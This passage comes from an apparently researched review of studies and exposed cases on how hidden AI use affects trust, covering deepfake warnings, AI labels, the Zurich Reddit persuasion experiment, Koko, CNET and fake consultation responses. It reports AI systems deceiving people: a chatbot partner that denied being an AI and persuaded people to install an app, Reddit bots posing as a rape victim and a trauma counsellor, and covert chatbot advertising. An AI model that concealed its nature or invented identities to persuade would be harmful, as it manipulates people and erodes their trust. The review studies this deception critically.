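In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, an article on the same kind of covert advertising, Tang and Shin (2026) report that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. Participants who said this had not necessarily lost trust in the chatbot. A person can also be glad of a recommendation and still object to how it was delivered. In both cases the findings concern the chatbot that carried the advertising, so they can't show whether people would become more suspicious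 of a chatbot without advertising.

### A friend who turns out to be a machine

The romance-scam experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* is the only one here that hid the AI's identity. In it, 22 people spent a week messaging two partners they believed were human. They rated the AI partner higher than the human on emotional trust. At the end, 46% tried an app when the AI asked them to, compared with 18% when the human asked.

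The researchers then said that one partner had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 answered correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. During the week, some had briefly suspected the AI partner, but nearly all of them had decided it was human. One participant had asked it directly about using AI, believed its denial, and wrote after the reveal, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

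The researchers attribute the good guesses to hindsight, with people reinterpreting oddities they had explained away at the time. If so, learning that a chatbot was hidden may make people overconfident that they can spot the next one. It could equally make them suspicious of real people who write with the same warmth. Neither reaction would be strong evidence of how much they trust a companion chatbot that introduces itself as AI.

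The follow-up questions did not cover trust in AI generally or willingness to use an openly labelled chatbot. People might be more willing to use one after discovering that they enjoyed an AI's company, or less willing because they felt humiliated. With 22 participants, mostly from a university community, the experiment could have detected only a large change even if it had included such questions.

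Hindsight also complicates interviews about exposure, because people who know about a deception may misremember how much they suspected. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem. Participants used a chatbot called Day, knowing it was an AI but not which conversational strategies it was following. In the interviews, the researchers revealed those strategies in stages so they could record how people had understood the conversation before each new detail changed their accounts. Asking about other chatbots at each stage would show when doubts about one system begin to spread to others, and whether a detail such as who wrote its instructions limits those doubts.

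## What warnings about bots and fakes do to trust in other content

Warning people about AI fakes makes them doubt genuine material too. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that a short warning raised suspicion of real political videos by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations without making people better at recognising a fake. Most research of this kind measures trust in things that people made, such as videos, news and personal profiles. It is good evidence that suspicion spreads to genuine content, but only a few of the experiments include AI labelled as such.

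### Profiles on a lodging site

The research goes back to *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019), which asked Americans to imagine choosing an Airbnb host. Participants read ten profiles, all written by real hosts, and rated each host's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. In the first of three studies, with 389 people, one group believed that the hosts had written the profiles. The other group watched a short video of an AI system writing profiles and saw a reminder label on each profile. Both groups gave the hosts an average of 66.64.

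In the second study, the researchers told participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the rest, but not which were which. This time, participants trusted hosts less when they suspected AI had written the profile. They placed each profile on a six-step scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated". For hosts whom earlier raters had found trustworthy, trust was 2.5 points lower for each step towards AI. For hosts whom those raters had scored poorly, the drop was about a third as large. Jakesch and colleagues call this the replicant effect, after the androids in the film *Blade Runner* that pass for human.

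The second study can't establish cause, because someone who dislikes a host may be more inclined to call the host's profile machine-written. The third study dealt with this by using preselected profiles that other people had found AI-like or human-like, and by randomly varying what 208 participants were told.

| What participants were told | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
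| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 | +1.8 |
| AI wrote some, with no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | −1.3 |
| AI wrote some, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 | −2.5 |
| AI wrote some, and participants first judged which | 69.4 | 66.2 | −3.2 |

*Average trust in the host, from 0 to 100, calculated from the published estimates. Gaps are calculated before rounding.*

Compared with the first row, the trust gap moved against the AI-like profiles by 3.1, 4.4 and 5.0 points, or roughly 0.2 to 0.3 SD. In the group without labels, which most resembles a public told that bots are present, trust in the AI-like profiles fell by less than a point. Most of the shift came from a rise in trust in human-like profiles, and that rise could be due to chance. A general warning may therefore move trust from some people to others as well as reduce it.

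The hosts who lost out had written their own profiles. Participants took colloquial writing and personal details as signs of a human author, and lists of facts as a sign of a machine. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) notes that most people can't reliably tell AI text from human text and often rely on false clues, such as wordiness and grammatical errors. It also raises the question of whether suspicion falls more heavily on some social groups than others. In an online community, a member who writes stiffly, perhaps in a second language, could come under suspicion because someone else used bots.

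According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, later studies found the replicant effect in chats, online dating and email. But it may not hold everywhere. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports no such effect, and notes that Airbnb is a business, where people may react to AI differently than they do on social media. The effect also seems to extend to video. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) ran two experiments with 2,000 people, using videos in which AI retouched speakers, replaced their backgrounds or turned them into avatars. AI mediation reduced both trust and people's confidence in their own judgement.

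The evidence on bot accounts is thinner. Jakesch and colleagues cite an experiment by Edwards and others in which people found a Twitter account equally credible whether it belonged to a bot or a person. But that experiment concerned a single account, and the replicant effect appears when people compare accounts of both kinds. Readers warned about astroturfing are like the group without labels in that they know some comments are fake but not which. If they react as that group did, they will have less trust in comments that look scripted, including sincere ones that supporters copied from a campaign's template.

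### Are people suspicious before anyone warns them?

In the health agency experiment by Long and colleagues, denying AI use had no measurable benefit over saying nothing about it, apparently because few people suspected AI. Posts with a denial scored 0.07 points higher for credibility on a seven-point scale (about 0.08 SD), a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). Long and colleagues caution against concluding that denial and silence are equivalent, because posts with a denial did score slightly higher.

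This doesn't contradict the replicant effect, because nobody had told those participants that they were looking at a mixture. They were in much the same position as the Airbnb raters who believed hosts had written everything. A denial might have more effect in the week after a scandal, when readers have a reason to wonder.

Mentioning AI may not by itself make people wary. In the British experiment reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a neutral introduction to AI had no clear effect on ratings of an unlabelled article. The experiments that produced widespread doubt used more alarming messages.

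### Deepfakes and false news

A deepfake is a realistic computer-made video of someone saying something they never said. For their first experiment, Ternovski and colleagues filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They also made a deepfake of the same speech. Each of 1,396 participants saw one version, and half saw a warning above it. The warning said that deepfakes could be convincing and that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about them.

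Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was fake, on a seven-point scale. The warning raised agreement by 0.50 points (0.3 SD) for the deepfake and by 0.73 points (0.5 SD) for the real video. An effective warning would have raised suspicion of the deepfake alone. The difference between the two increases may be due to chance, but there is no sign that people got better at telling the videos apart.

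The second experiment used a real recording of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, which is an unusual position in his party. Among 1,925 people who knew Romney's party, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%, an effect of 0.2 SD. Those who saw the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had at some time supported access to abortion.

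These figures probably overstate the effect of a news story about deepfakes. The warning appeared directly above the clip, and people reasonably assume that a notice placed there refers to the clip. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that people usually hear about deepfakes from the news, often long before they see a particular clip, and say they don't know how quickly the doubt fades. They also note that repeated coverage could have a larger effect than one notice.

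Such doubt has had consequences outside the laboratory. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of faking a video of high school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had altered the video.

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested warnings less directly related to the content participants judged. They randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to conditions that included explainer videos about ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Some videos showed how to make political disinformation with these tools, and others showed how to make art. Participants then judged whether news items were true or false. The videos made them more likely to call news false, but no better at distinguishing true items from false ones.

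That conclusion depends on separating readers' ability to tell true from false from their readiness to call anything fake, which a simple count of detected fakes confuses. Suppose someone reads ten false headlines and ten true ones, and calls five of the false ones and three of the true ones fake. After a warning, they call seven of the false ones and five of the true ones fake. The warning would look like a success if only the detected fakes were counted, but the reader also rejects more true headlines. The standard measure of discrimination, which converts each rate to a position on a bell curve and takes the difference, is 0.52 both before and after, so only the reader's readiness to say "fake" has changed.

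Some kinds of instruction work better than warnings. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports a study in which written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Ternovski and colleagues also cite training that helped somewhat, though the benefit varied by viewer and video. Training probably works better because people learn what to look for, while a bare warning only gives them reason to worry. News of a covert deployment is usually closer to a bare warning, because readers learn that they were fooled but not how to avoid it next time.

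### A newspaper that tested its own readers

Doubt doesn't always drive readers away. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, ran an experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, in early 2025. About half of 17,199 readers, nearly all of them subscribers, took a quiz on telling AI-generated pictures from real ones and got 28% of the answers right. The others took a quiz on where news pictures had been taken and got 88% right.

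Readers who took the AI quiz were 0.31 SD more worried about misinformation. They also trusted every outlet and platform in the survey slightly less, including TikTok, public television and the *Süddeutsche* itself. The drop was about 0.04 to 0.07 SD for each one and about 0.09 SD for all of them combined. This spillover was very small compared with the increase in worry.

The same readers then used the newspaper more. Their daily visits rose by about 2.5% over the next three days relative to the other group, and after five months roughly a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which fakes make every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can filter some of them out. Readers in the model trust the newspaper less but need it more, because the alternatives have lost even more reliability.

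An alternative explanation is that readers may have been grateful to the newspaper for alerting them to the problem with the quiz. A competitor that stayed silent couldn't expect the same credit. The worry also seems to fade, as a February 2026 follow-up with a different sample of 1,683 people found no difference in concern about misinformation (−0.02 SD).

If the model is right, the maker of a well-run, openly labelled AI product might gain customers after a scandal even as its trust ratings fell. But the experiment tested a newspaper that advertises its human reporting, and readers who have just failed to recognise AI pictures have much more reason to turn to journalists than to another AI.

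### News of progress in AI

News about AI can leave people wary of AI even when it doesn't mention deception. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, showed a representative sample of 1,491 Americans short texts about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. One group read about advances in AI, and the other read about advances in other sciences. Participants then said how much they trusted each advance.

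| Field | AI advance | Other advance | Trust in the AI advance, relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Babies learn language from rhythm | −0.75 SD |
| Medicine | Detecting cervical cancer from images | Treating ovarian cancer with mRNA | −0.23 SD |
| Dating | Companion chatbots such as Replika | Brain chemistry of romantic love | −1.22 SD |

The title overstates what the experiment shows. Nobody rated the advances without reading about them, so the experiment doesn't show that learning about AI changed anyone's trust. It shows that people trusted these AI advances less than the alternatives, but the two items in each pair also differ in ways unrelated to AI. Only the medical pair compares two things with a similar purpose, and it has by far the smallest gap in trust. The dating pair compares a commercial product with a finding about the brain, which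 nobody could sell to participants or use to deceive them.

Still, the participants were judging AI that the texts openly described as AI, which few other experiments in this field ask people to do. Their reasons varied by application. Fear accounted for the largest measured part of the gap in linguistics, while in medicine it was a lack of excitement, and in dating it was doubt that the technology would benefit humanity. If exposing a covert chatbot works by frightening people, these results suggest that it would damage trust in language models more than trust in medical AI. Nikolova and Angrisani didn't test this, since none of their texts was about covert use.

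### What labels do to unlabelled material

Labelling only some content can help covert AI by making unlabelled content look more trustworthy. Pennycook and colleagues found this "implied truth effect" with fact-checking warnings on news. Reviewing that work in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) note that the effect occurs even after the labelling policy has been explained to participants.

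Part of this gain is reasonable. Suppose that AI made 50 of the 100 pictures on a site, and the site labels 30 of those. Of the 70 unlabelled pictures, 20 come from AI, or 29%. Without any labels, a viewer's best guess at the chance that a given picture came from AI would have been 50%. Viewers go wrong if they treat the 29% as zero, or assume that a picture that isn't from AI must be accurate. Whoever posted the 20 unlabelled AI pictures benefits from both mistakes, and also from the reasonable part of the gain.

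Some evidence suggests that AI labels have this effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed American and European participants 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a claim. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI pictures, and a third saw labels that were sometimes missing or wrong. People in the two groups with labels were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, but their belief in true claims with human-made pictures didn't change.

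Participants seem to have read the labels as a verdict on the claim. Labels did help a little with false claims that came with AI pictures. People correctly rejected 85% of these when the picture had a label and 82% when it didn't. But the side effects outweighed this benefit, and people who saw labels were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. (The discrimination score fell from 0.47 to 0.41.)

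The effect is not well established. Altay and Gilardi looked for it with AI labels on headlines and didn't find it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that pictures may work differently from text, but their experiment is weaker evidence about covert AI than about misleading photographs. They conclude that labels make people more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled AI pictures. But the group with missing labels was worse at spotting these claims than the group with correct labels, which could happen just because a useful warning was missing. To show that labels on other pictures make unlabelled AI pictures more convincing, they would have to compare the unlabelled AI pictures in the group with missing labels with the same pictures in the group that saw no labels at all.

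One remedy is to mark human work too. Mitrevska and colleagues argue for labelling human-made content alongside AI content, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that YouTube shows a "captured with a camera" notice when a file's metadata confirms it. The finding that the health agency gained almost nothing by denying AI use suggests that such marks won't raise trust much among people who suspect nothing. They would be more useful to people who have just learned that unlabelled material may be fake.

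Revealing covert AI use works against the implied truth effect. In the example with 100 pictures, suppose news reports reveal that the site had labelled only 10 of the 50 AI pictures, not 30. The chance that an unlabelled picture comes from AI is then 40 in 90, or 44%, so a missing label means very little. Trust in unlabelled pictures should fall, which would narrow the gap in trust between them and labelled ones. A researcher who measured only that gap might wrongly conclude that the scandal had increased trust in labelled AI pictures.

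### Labelled AI in a mixed setting

The Airbnb experiments are the closest evidence on labelled AI. Labelled profiles were trusted as much as human ones when every profile had the label, and less when only some did. The label therefore reduced trust only when people could compare labelled profiles with human ones. Exposing covert AI could create that comparison on a site where people had thought everyone was human. But where AI labels are already in use, people know from them that the site has both AI and human profiles. Much of the replicant effect should then already be included in the usual loss of trust from labelling, and a scandal would add to that loss only by making people care more about whether a profile is AI or human.

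A scandal could also damage trust in the labels. Most of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants expected people to lose trust in a labelling system if they learned that some AI pictures had no label. Yet participants who saw faulty labels still relied on them. They may not have noticed the faults, since 72% of them thought they had seen unlabelled AI pictures, compared with 67% of participants whose labels were all correct. The question was leading, but the answers suggest that people can suspect hidden AI and still let the labels guide them. Nobody told participants which labels were wrong before they judged the posts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept relying on labels after finding out.

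Labelled AI is most likely to lose trust by comparison when it appears next to human work, such as an AI-written review among customers' reviews. A customer who opens a bank's chatbot isn't comparing it with a person on the same page, so the replicant effect gives little reason to expect news of bots on a forum to make that customer trust the chatbot less.

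## Exposed cases and what was recorded afterwards

None of the best-known exposures of covert AI has a before-and-after measurement of trust in labelled AI. The recorded reactions are anger, apologies, dismissals and new rules, nearly all concerning whoever got caught. The closest to such a measurement is the reliability rating that Wikipedia's editors give CNET, a technology website, but they also lowered that rating for the period after a change of owner. The cases are more useful for showing what people object to and how organisations respond to being found out.

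### The Reddit experiment

The University of Zurich researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds outside a laboratory. Members of r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, others argue against it, and the author awards a "delta" to any reply that shifts their view. According to the extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three ways of writing a reply. The first used only the post. The second added the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on replies that had earned deltas.

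For each post the models drafted 16 replies, and another model chose one in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with 3% for replies by people. These rates are the closest the case comes to a behavioural measure of trust, but they all date from before the exposure, when members thought they were arguing with a person. No matching rates exist for the period afterwards.

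The researchers also wrote that members never raised concerns that AI had produced the comments. This is only weak evidence that nobody suspected it and that the exposure came as a surprise, because the forum's rules tell members not to accuse each other of using AI. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that 21 of the original 34 accounts received shadow bans within two weeks, which hid their posts from the rest of the forum. Together, the other 13 posted 10 to 15 times a day, about 0.2% of the forum's 7,000 daily posts.

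The researchers revealed the experiment themselves, but only after it was over. They wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told its 3.8 million members on 26 April. The moderators reported about 1,700 comments and listed some of the people the accounts had pretended to be, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The researchers defended the study, saying it would have been impossible if members had known about it. Earlier experiments on AI persuasion had used paid volunteers who knew they were being watched, whereas real manipulators give no warning. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. They apologised for the disruption but stood by their decisions.

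The researchers' claim to have screened out harmful comments is hard to accept, because The Decoder describes one account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. Citing the university's ethics committee in their defence is only partly convincing. According to a university spokeswoman quoted by Ho, the committee warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and gave the researchers non-binding advice to tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

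The moderators said they would have refused permission for the experiment. They filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication, which they argued would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the university's first response, in which it called the risks minimal and the insights important, and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The university had given the principal investigator a formal warning.

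Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Lee also said that Reddit had not known about the experiment until afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. By 30 April the university had said that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

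### What the released comments add

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* analyses the 1,532 comments in it. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity for itself, such as a profession, an ethnic group or a history of trauma. In 46%, it referred to the identity of the person it was answering, and about two-thirds of comments did one or the other. An AI model sorted the comments, and the researchers found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its decisions about identity.

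A human who falsely claimed to be a rape survivor to win an argument would also have caused outrage. The accounts also made some claim to authority in nearly every comment, whereas earlier studies of the same forum found that most human comments make none.

Researchers could use the archive to separate, at least roughly, anger at the invented identities from anger at the hidden AI. More than half of the comments contained no invented identity. If the invented identities caused most of the damage, members who got a reply from a supposed survivor should have reduced their posting more than members who got a plain argument. The two groups weren't randomly assigned, though, and the accounts may have used invented identities mainly in the most sensitive discussions. The comparison would also measure trust in the forum, which is very different from trust in an assistant labelled as AI.

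### What happened to the forum

Some feared at the time that suspicion would spread to real people. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Some of the roughly 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement also discussed trust.

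Readers who commented on the Retraction Watch article disagreed about how suspicious people should be. One expected to become impossible to persuade online if AI became common there. Another had no doubt that the members of a small group for a 15-year-old video game were human, because the commenter had come to know many of them well. A third thought the trust that the experiment broke had been misplaced to begin with.

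*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that around 2.5% of a sample of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI-generated. Detection software makes mistakes, and the share surely varies between forums. But if the estimate is roughly right, members had encountered far more hidden AI than the Zurich team's 0.2%, and some loss of trust in anonymous strangers would have been reasonable.

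The published accounts of the case don't include the number of members who left or posted less. Reddit as a whole kept growing, from about 108 million daily users in the first quarter of 2025 to 110 million in the second. That rules out a mass departure from the site, but r/ChangeMyView is far too small for any losses there to show in the total.

Changes to the rules are just as hard to interpret. The forum already banned undisclosed AI, and moderators elsewhere on Reddit had started writing AI rules soon after ChatGPT's release, more than two years before the exposure. In May 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would use outside services to check that users were human. According to a March 2026 news report cited in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026), Reddit was considering checks of users' faces, but by then it had many other reasons to worry about bots.

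A rise in accusations of AI use would be the most direct sign of suspicion, but accusations were probably rising anyway. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) follows r/RealOrAI, a forum where members guess whether items are real or AI-made. The odds of members calling a real item AI rose by about 16% a month over the study. Their accuracy on AI items improved at a similar rate, so they seem to have become more willing to say "AI" in general. An analyst would have to subtract a similar trend from any rise in accusations on r/ChangeMyView after April 2025.

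The moderators' response hints at a contrast effect, in which one party's wrongdoing makes others look better. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. They also said they were happy to help researchers who asked first. Their anger at one team had not turned them against all research on AI persuasion. But they were a few volunteers who knew more about the case than almost anyone, and they were judging how research should be done, which doesn't show whether they trusted ChatGPT.

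### Koko

Two years earlier, another experiment caused a similar scandal, although its organiser said that nobody had hidden anything. Koko is an online service where people exchange messages of emotional support. On 6 January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help write about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people. Human helpers could edit the AI's drafts or send them unchanged.

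Morris wrote that people rated messages written with a machine's help higher than those humans wrote alone, and that replies took half as long. He said the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped, because simulated empathy felt empty, and that Koko had therefore withdrawn the feature.

Many readers took this to mean that Koko had secretly used AI on people in distress, and they were furious. Morris then explained that helpers had chosen to use the tool and that each message carried a note saying it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". By his account, the deployment that angered the public was labelled, though people may not have noticed or understood the label at first.

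Morris gave ratings for Koko's messages but no figures for the decline he reported after people learned of the AI. The size of the decline is therefore unknown, as is whether people were reacting to a late discovery or to a label. His remark is often treated as evidence that exposure destroys trust, but it covered only people's judgments of Koko's messages, and whether they went on to avoid other mental health chatbots is unknown.

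### Fake comments to a regulator

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comment on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

Broadband companies had paid for a campaign opposing the rules that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. The marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most faked people's consent and used names and addresses they already had. A 19-year-old college student sent 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules, using software that supplied made-up names.

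This was astroturfing on an enormous scale, but very little of it involved anything people would now call AI. The student's software filled in a form again and again. Jeff Kao, a data scientist who studied the comments in 2017, found 1.3 million that looked like the work of a mail-merge program, which filled a template by choosing among synonyms for each phrase. Kao needed language-processing software to recognise that they belonged together.

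In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, ran a test in which he used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments the federal website received on it. Weiss then told the agency which ones to disregard. In a follow-up survey, people did no better than chance at telling the machine's comments from human ones.

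No survey of trust accompanied either episode. The attorney general's office counted fake comments and won more than $4 million in penalties from three marketing firms, but it had no reason to ask whether the public now trusted consultations less. People in 2017 mostly heard about "bots" and stolen identities, so they would probably have directed any distrust at lobbyists and the FCC.

### The vape consultation

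In October 2026, newspapers reported a similar case as an AI scandal. Bowthorpe (2026) told doctors in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* that AI bots had written more than three-quarters of the responses to a British consultation on smoking and vaping. The Guardian also attributed these responses to AI bots.

These reports are based on a short paper by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore in *Tobacco Control*, which the University of Bath summarises in *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). The consultation received 118,756 responses in late 2023, and the health department classified 90,835 of them as fraudulent. Of the remaining respondents, 79.6% favoured restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted the excluded responses, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions.

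Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) explains that Maani and Gilmore's paper refers to bots and automated responses without stating what technology produced them, and that the "AI" label came from the Guardian. The responses suggest a very simple tool. None contained any written text, and all but two answered just three multiple-choice questions, which a short script could have done in 2003.

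We don't know who sent them either. Maani and Gilmore think the scale and consistency point to a coordinated campaign, but write that they can't attribute it to anyone. They couldn't check the department's classification because the department refused to release the technical data. It described only in general terms how it had identified the bots. The bots' answers didn't fit the order in which a person would move through the form, and many were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses.

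That description had been public for well over two years. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) gives the number of fraudulent responses and explains how officials spotted them. The fraud was exposed twice, first in the methods section of an official document and then, with "AI" added, in the national press. The obvious date for measuring the effect on trust would be 27 October 2026, although the facts had changed very little since February 2024.

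People can lose trust in AI over a case that involved no AI if they hear that it did. Someone who reads about "AI bots" can't tell that the bots only ticked boxes, and researchers who use press coverage to date AI scandals will include cases like this one.

The consultation also involved openly declared machine analysis, which nobody seems to have objected to. The department said it had sorted individuals' written answers with topic modelling, in which software groups texts by shared words, and that at least two officials had reviewed the groups for each question. This is close to a case of disclosed AI used alongside an exposed covert deployment. A survey could have tested whether people who knew about the bots had less confidence in the sorting. The reactions that Bot Mutiny quotes are about the danger of fake responses, and none of them mentions the sorting.

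The people quoted, all campaigners and researchers, were worried about consultations. Maani said that future campaigns might be harder to catch. Azzurra Moores of Demos, a think tank, warned that any barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. The department said its controls had worked, since it had removed the fake responses and the ban had gone ahead. This case could leave a reader more confident in the department, which caught the bots unaided, but less confident in online consultations generally.

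According to the official document, every respondent had to say whether they had links to the tobacco industry, and 307 responses declared some. The government summarised their views but ignored them when it decided on policy. Whoever sent the bots would have reversed the result on disposable vapes if nobody had noticed. The government had good reasons for its rule, including an international treaty, but the rule gave respondents an incentive to hide their links. Operators deciding whether to label their AI face the same incentive.

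### CNET

CNET began publishing AI-written explainers on personal finance in November 2022, under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers who clicked on the byline could learn that the articles came from "automation technology" and that an editor had checked them. In January 2023 an online marketer posted about this, and the website Futurism reported that CNET had been quietly publishing AI articles.

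CNET disclosed that it used AI to write the articles, but few readers would have found the disclosure, so it is debatable whether the use was covert. The disclosure didn't help CNET much. Futurism soon found serious mistakes, including a claim that $10,000 in an account paying 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. CNET reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them. It did not review a comparable set of articles by its human writers, so we can't tell from the 53% correction rate how much worse the AI was.

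CNET paused the project and made its disclosures easier to see. In June 2023 it published a policy promising that AI would not write entire stories. Its staff had announced a union the month before, and the use of AI was one of their concerns.

Wikipedia's editors keep a public list rating the reliability of sources, which provides something like a before-and-after measure of trust in CNET. They rate its articles from before October 2020 as generally reliable. They reached no consensus on the following two years, because they thought standards had slipped after the marketing company Red Ventures bought the site. They rate it as generally unreliable from November 2022, when the AI articles began.

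The rating therefore fell when the AI articles appeared, but the editors were reacting to errors at least as much as to concealment, and they already had doubts about the owner, Red Ventures. They also discussed whether to distrust its other websites, including Bankrate. Bankrate had published AI articles of its own, so this discussion is not clear evidence of spillover. The editors are also unrepresentative of the public, since they volunteer their time to debate the reliability of sources.

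CNET also lost most of its value between 2020, when Red Ventures bought it for $500 million, and 2024, when Red Ventures sold it for a little over $100 million. Advertising revenue and search traffic were falling for many online publishers in those years, and nobody has worked out how much of CNET's loss, if any, was due to the 77 personal finance articles.

### Sports Illustrated and the Chicago Sun-Times

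In November 2023 Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews credited to people who didn't exist. The portrait of one of them, "Drew Ortiz", was for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, removed the reviews and blamed a supplier, AdVon Commerce. AdVon said humans had written the reviews under pen names, but people Futurism spoke to said AI had written some of them.

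The faces were AI-generated, the authors were invented, and the origin of the text remains disputed. Arena ended its contract with AdVon. In December it dismissed its chief executive, without citing the reviews as the reason. The following month it missed a payment for the right to publish the magazine, lost its licence and announced mass layoffs. The AI scandal's effect on Sports Illustrated's readership would therefore be hard to separate from the effects of this near-collapse.

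In a more recent case, the use of AI was hidden even from the publisher. On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. A syndicate had supplied the supplement, and the freelancer who compiled it admitted using AI without checking the results. Readers noticed the invented titles and spread the news on social media.

The Sun-Times apologised, removed the supplement from its digital edition and told subscribers they would not be charged for it. It also promised to make clear when content came from an outside company. No published figures separate the effect on its readership from that of other changes at the paper, which had lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts that spring. As with CNET, much of the anger was about plain errors, and a list of 15 real books might have attracted no attention even if AI had written it.

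The two publishers that changed their notices did so only after being caught. After a wave of exposures, a growing number of the organisations that label their AI will be ones that once hid it, and some readers may take a label as a sign of past trouble. If most people forget the scandal and remember only that the publisher is open about AI, the labels will have worked as intended. These cases provide no evidence for either outcome.

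### Why cases can't settle the question

None of these cases has a comparison group, because no similar population missed the news, and AI was changing quickly at the same time. The scandals were also close together. Koko and CNET both made the news within about six weeks of ChatGPT's launch and within a week of each other, and the Reddit and Sun-Times cases were about three weeks apart. Even with a perfect monthly survey, researchers would struggle to tell which event had changed opinion, or whether people had formed their views by trying chatbots themselves.

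Those who speak up after a scandal are also a small and unusual group. If every comment under the Reddit announcement came from a different member, 1,500 comments would represent 0.04% of the forum. The other members may have been angry, amused or unaware. Journalists choose the most striking reactions from those who speak up, and they call ethicists and moderators before people who were indifferent. Even a person quoted as a critic could have mixed views. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that the experiment had left him feeling violated, but he also thought that the researchers meant well and were right about the threat from AI.

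In every case, people had something besides hidden AI to object to.

| Case | Was AI hidden? | What else people could object to | What someone measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Yes | False identities, profiling, no consent | Persuasion, before the exposure |
| Koko | Disputed | Experimenting on people in distress | Ratings of messages |
| FCC | Little or no AI | Stolen names, industry money | Number of fake comments |
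| Vape consultation | Unknown | Fraud, possible commercial motive | Number and direction of fake responses |
| CNET | Disclosed behind a click | Errors in financial advice | Corrections, Wikipedia's rating |
| Sports Illustrated | Portraits yes, text disputed | Invented authors | Nothing about trust |
| Chicago Sun-Times | Yes, even from the paper | Books that don't exist | Nothing about trust |

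Covert AI that works well and tells no obvious lies tends to stay hidden, so most known cases are ones in which the AI made glaring mistakes, someone confessed, or an investigator was already looking. Maani made the same point about bot campaigns when he told the Guardian that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". The public is therefore reacting to an unusually bad selection of cases. If detection improves and exposures start to include competent, harmless uses of undisclosed AI, people may react much more mildly.

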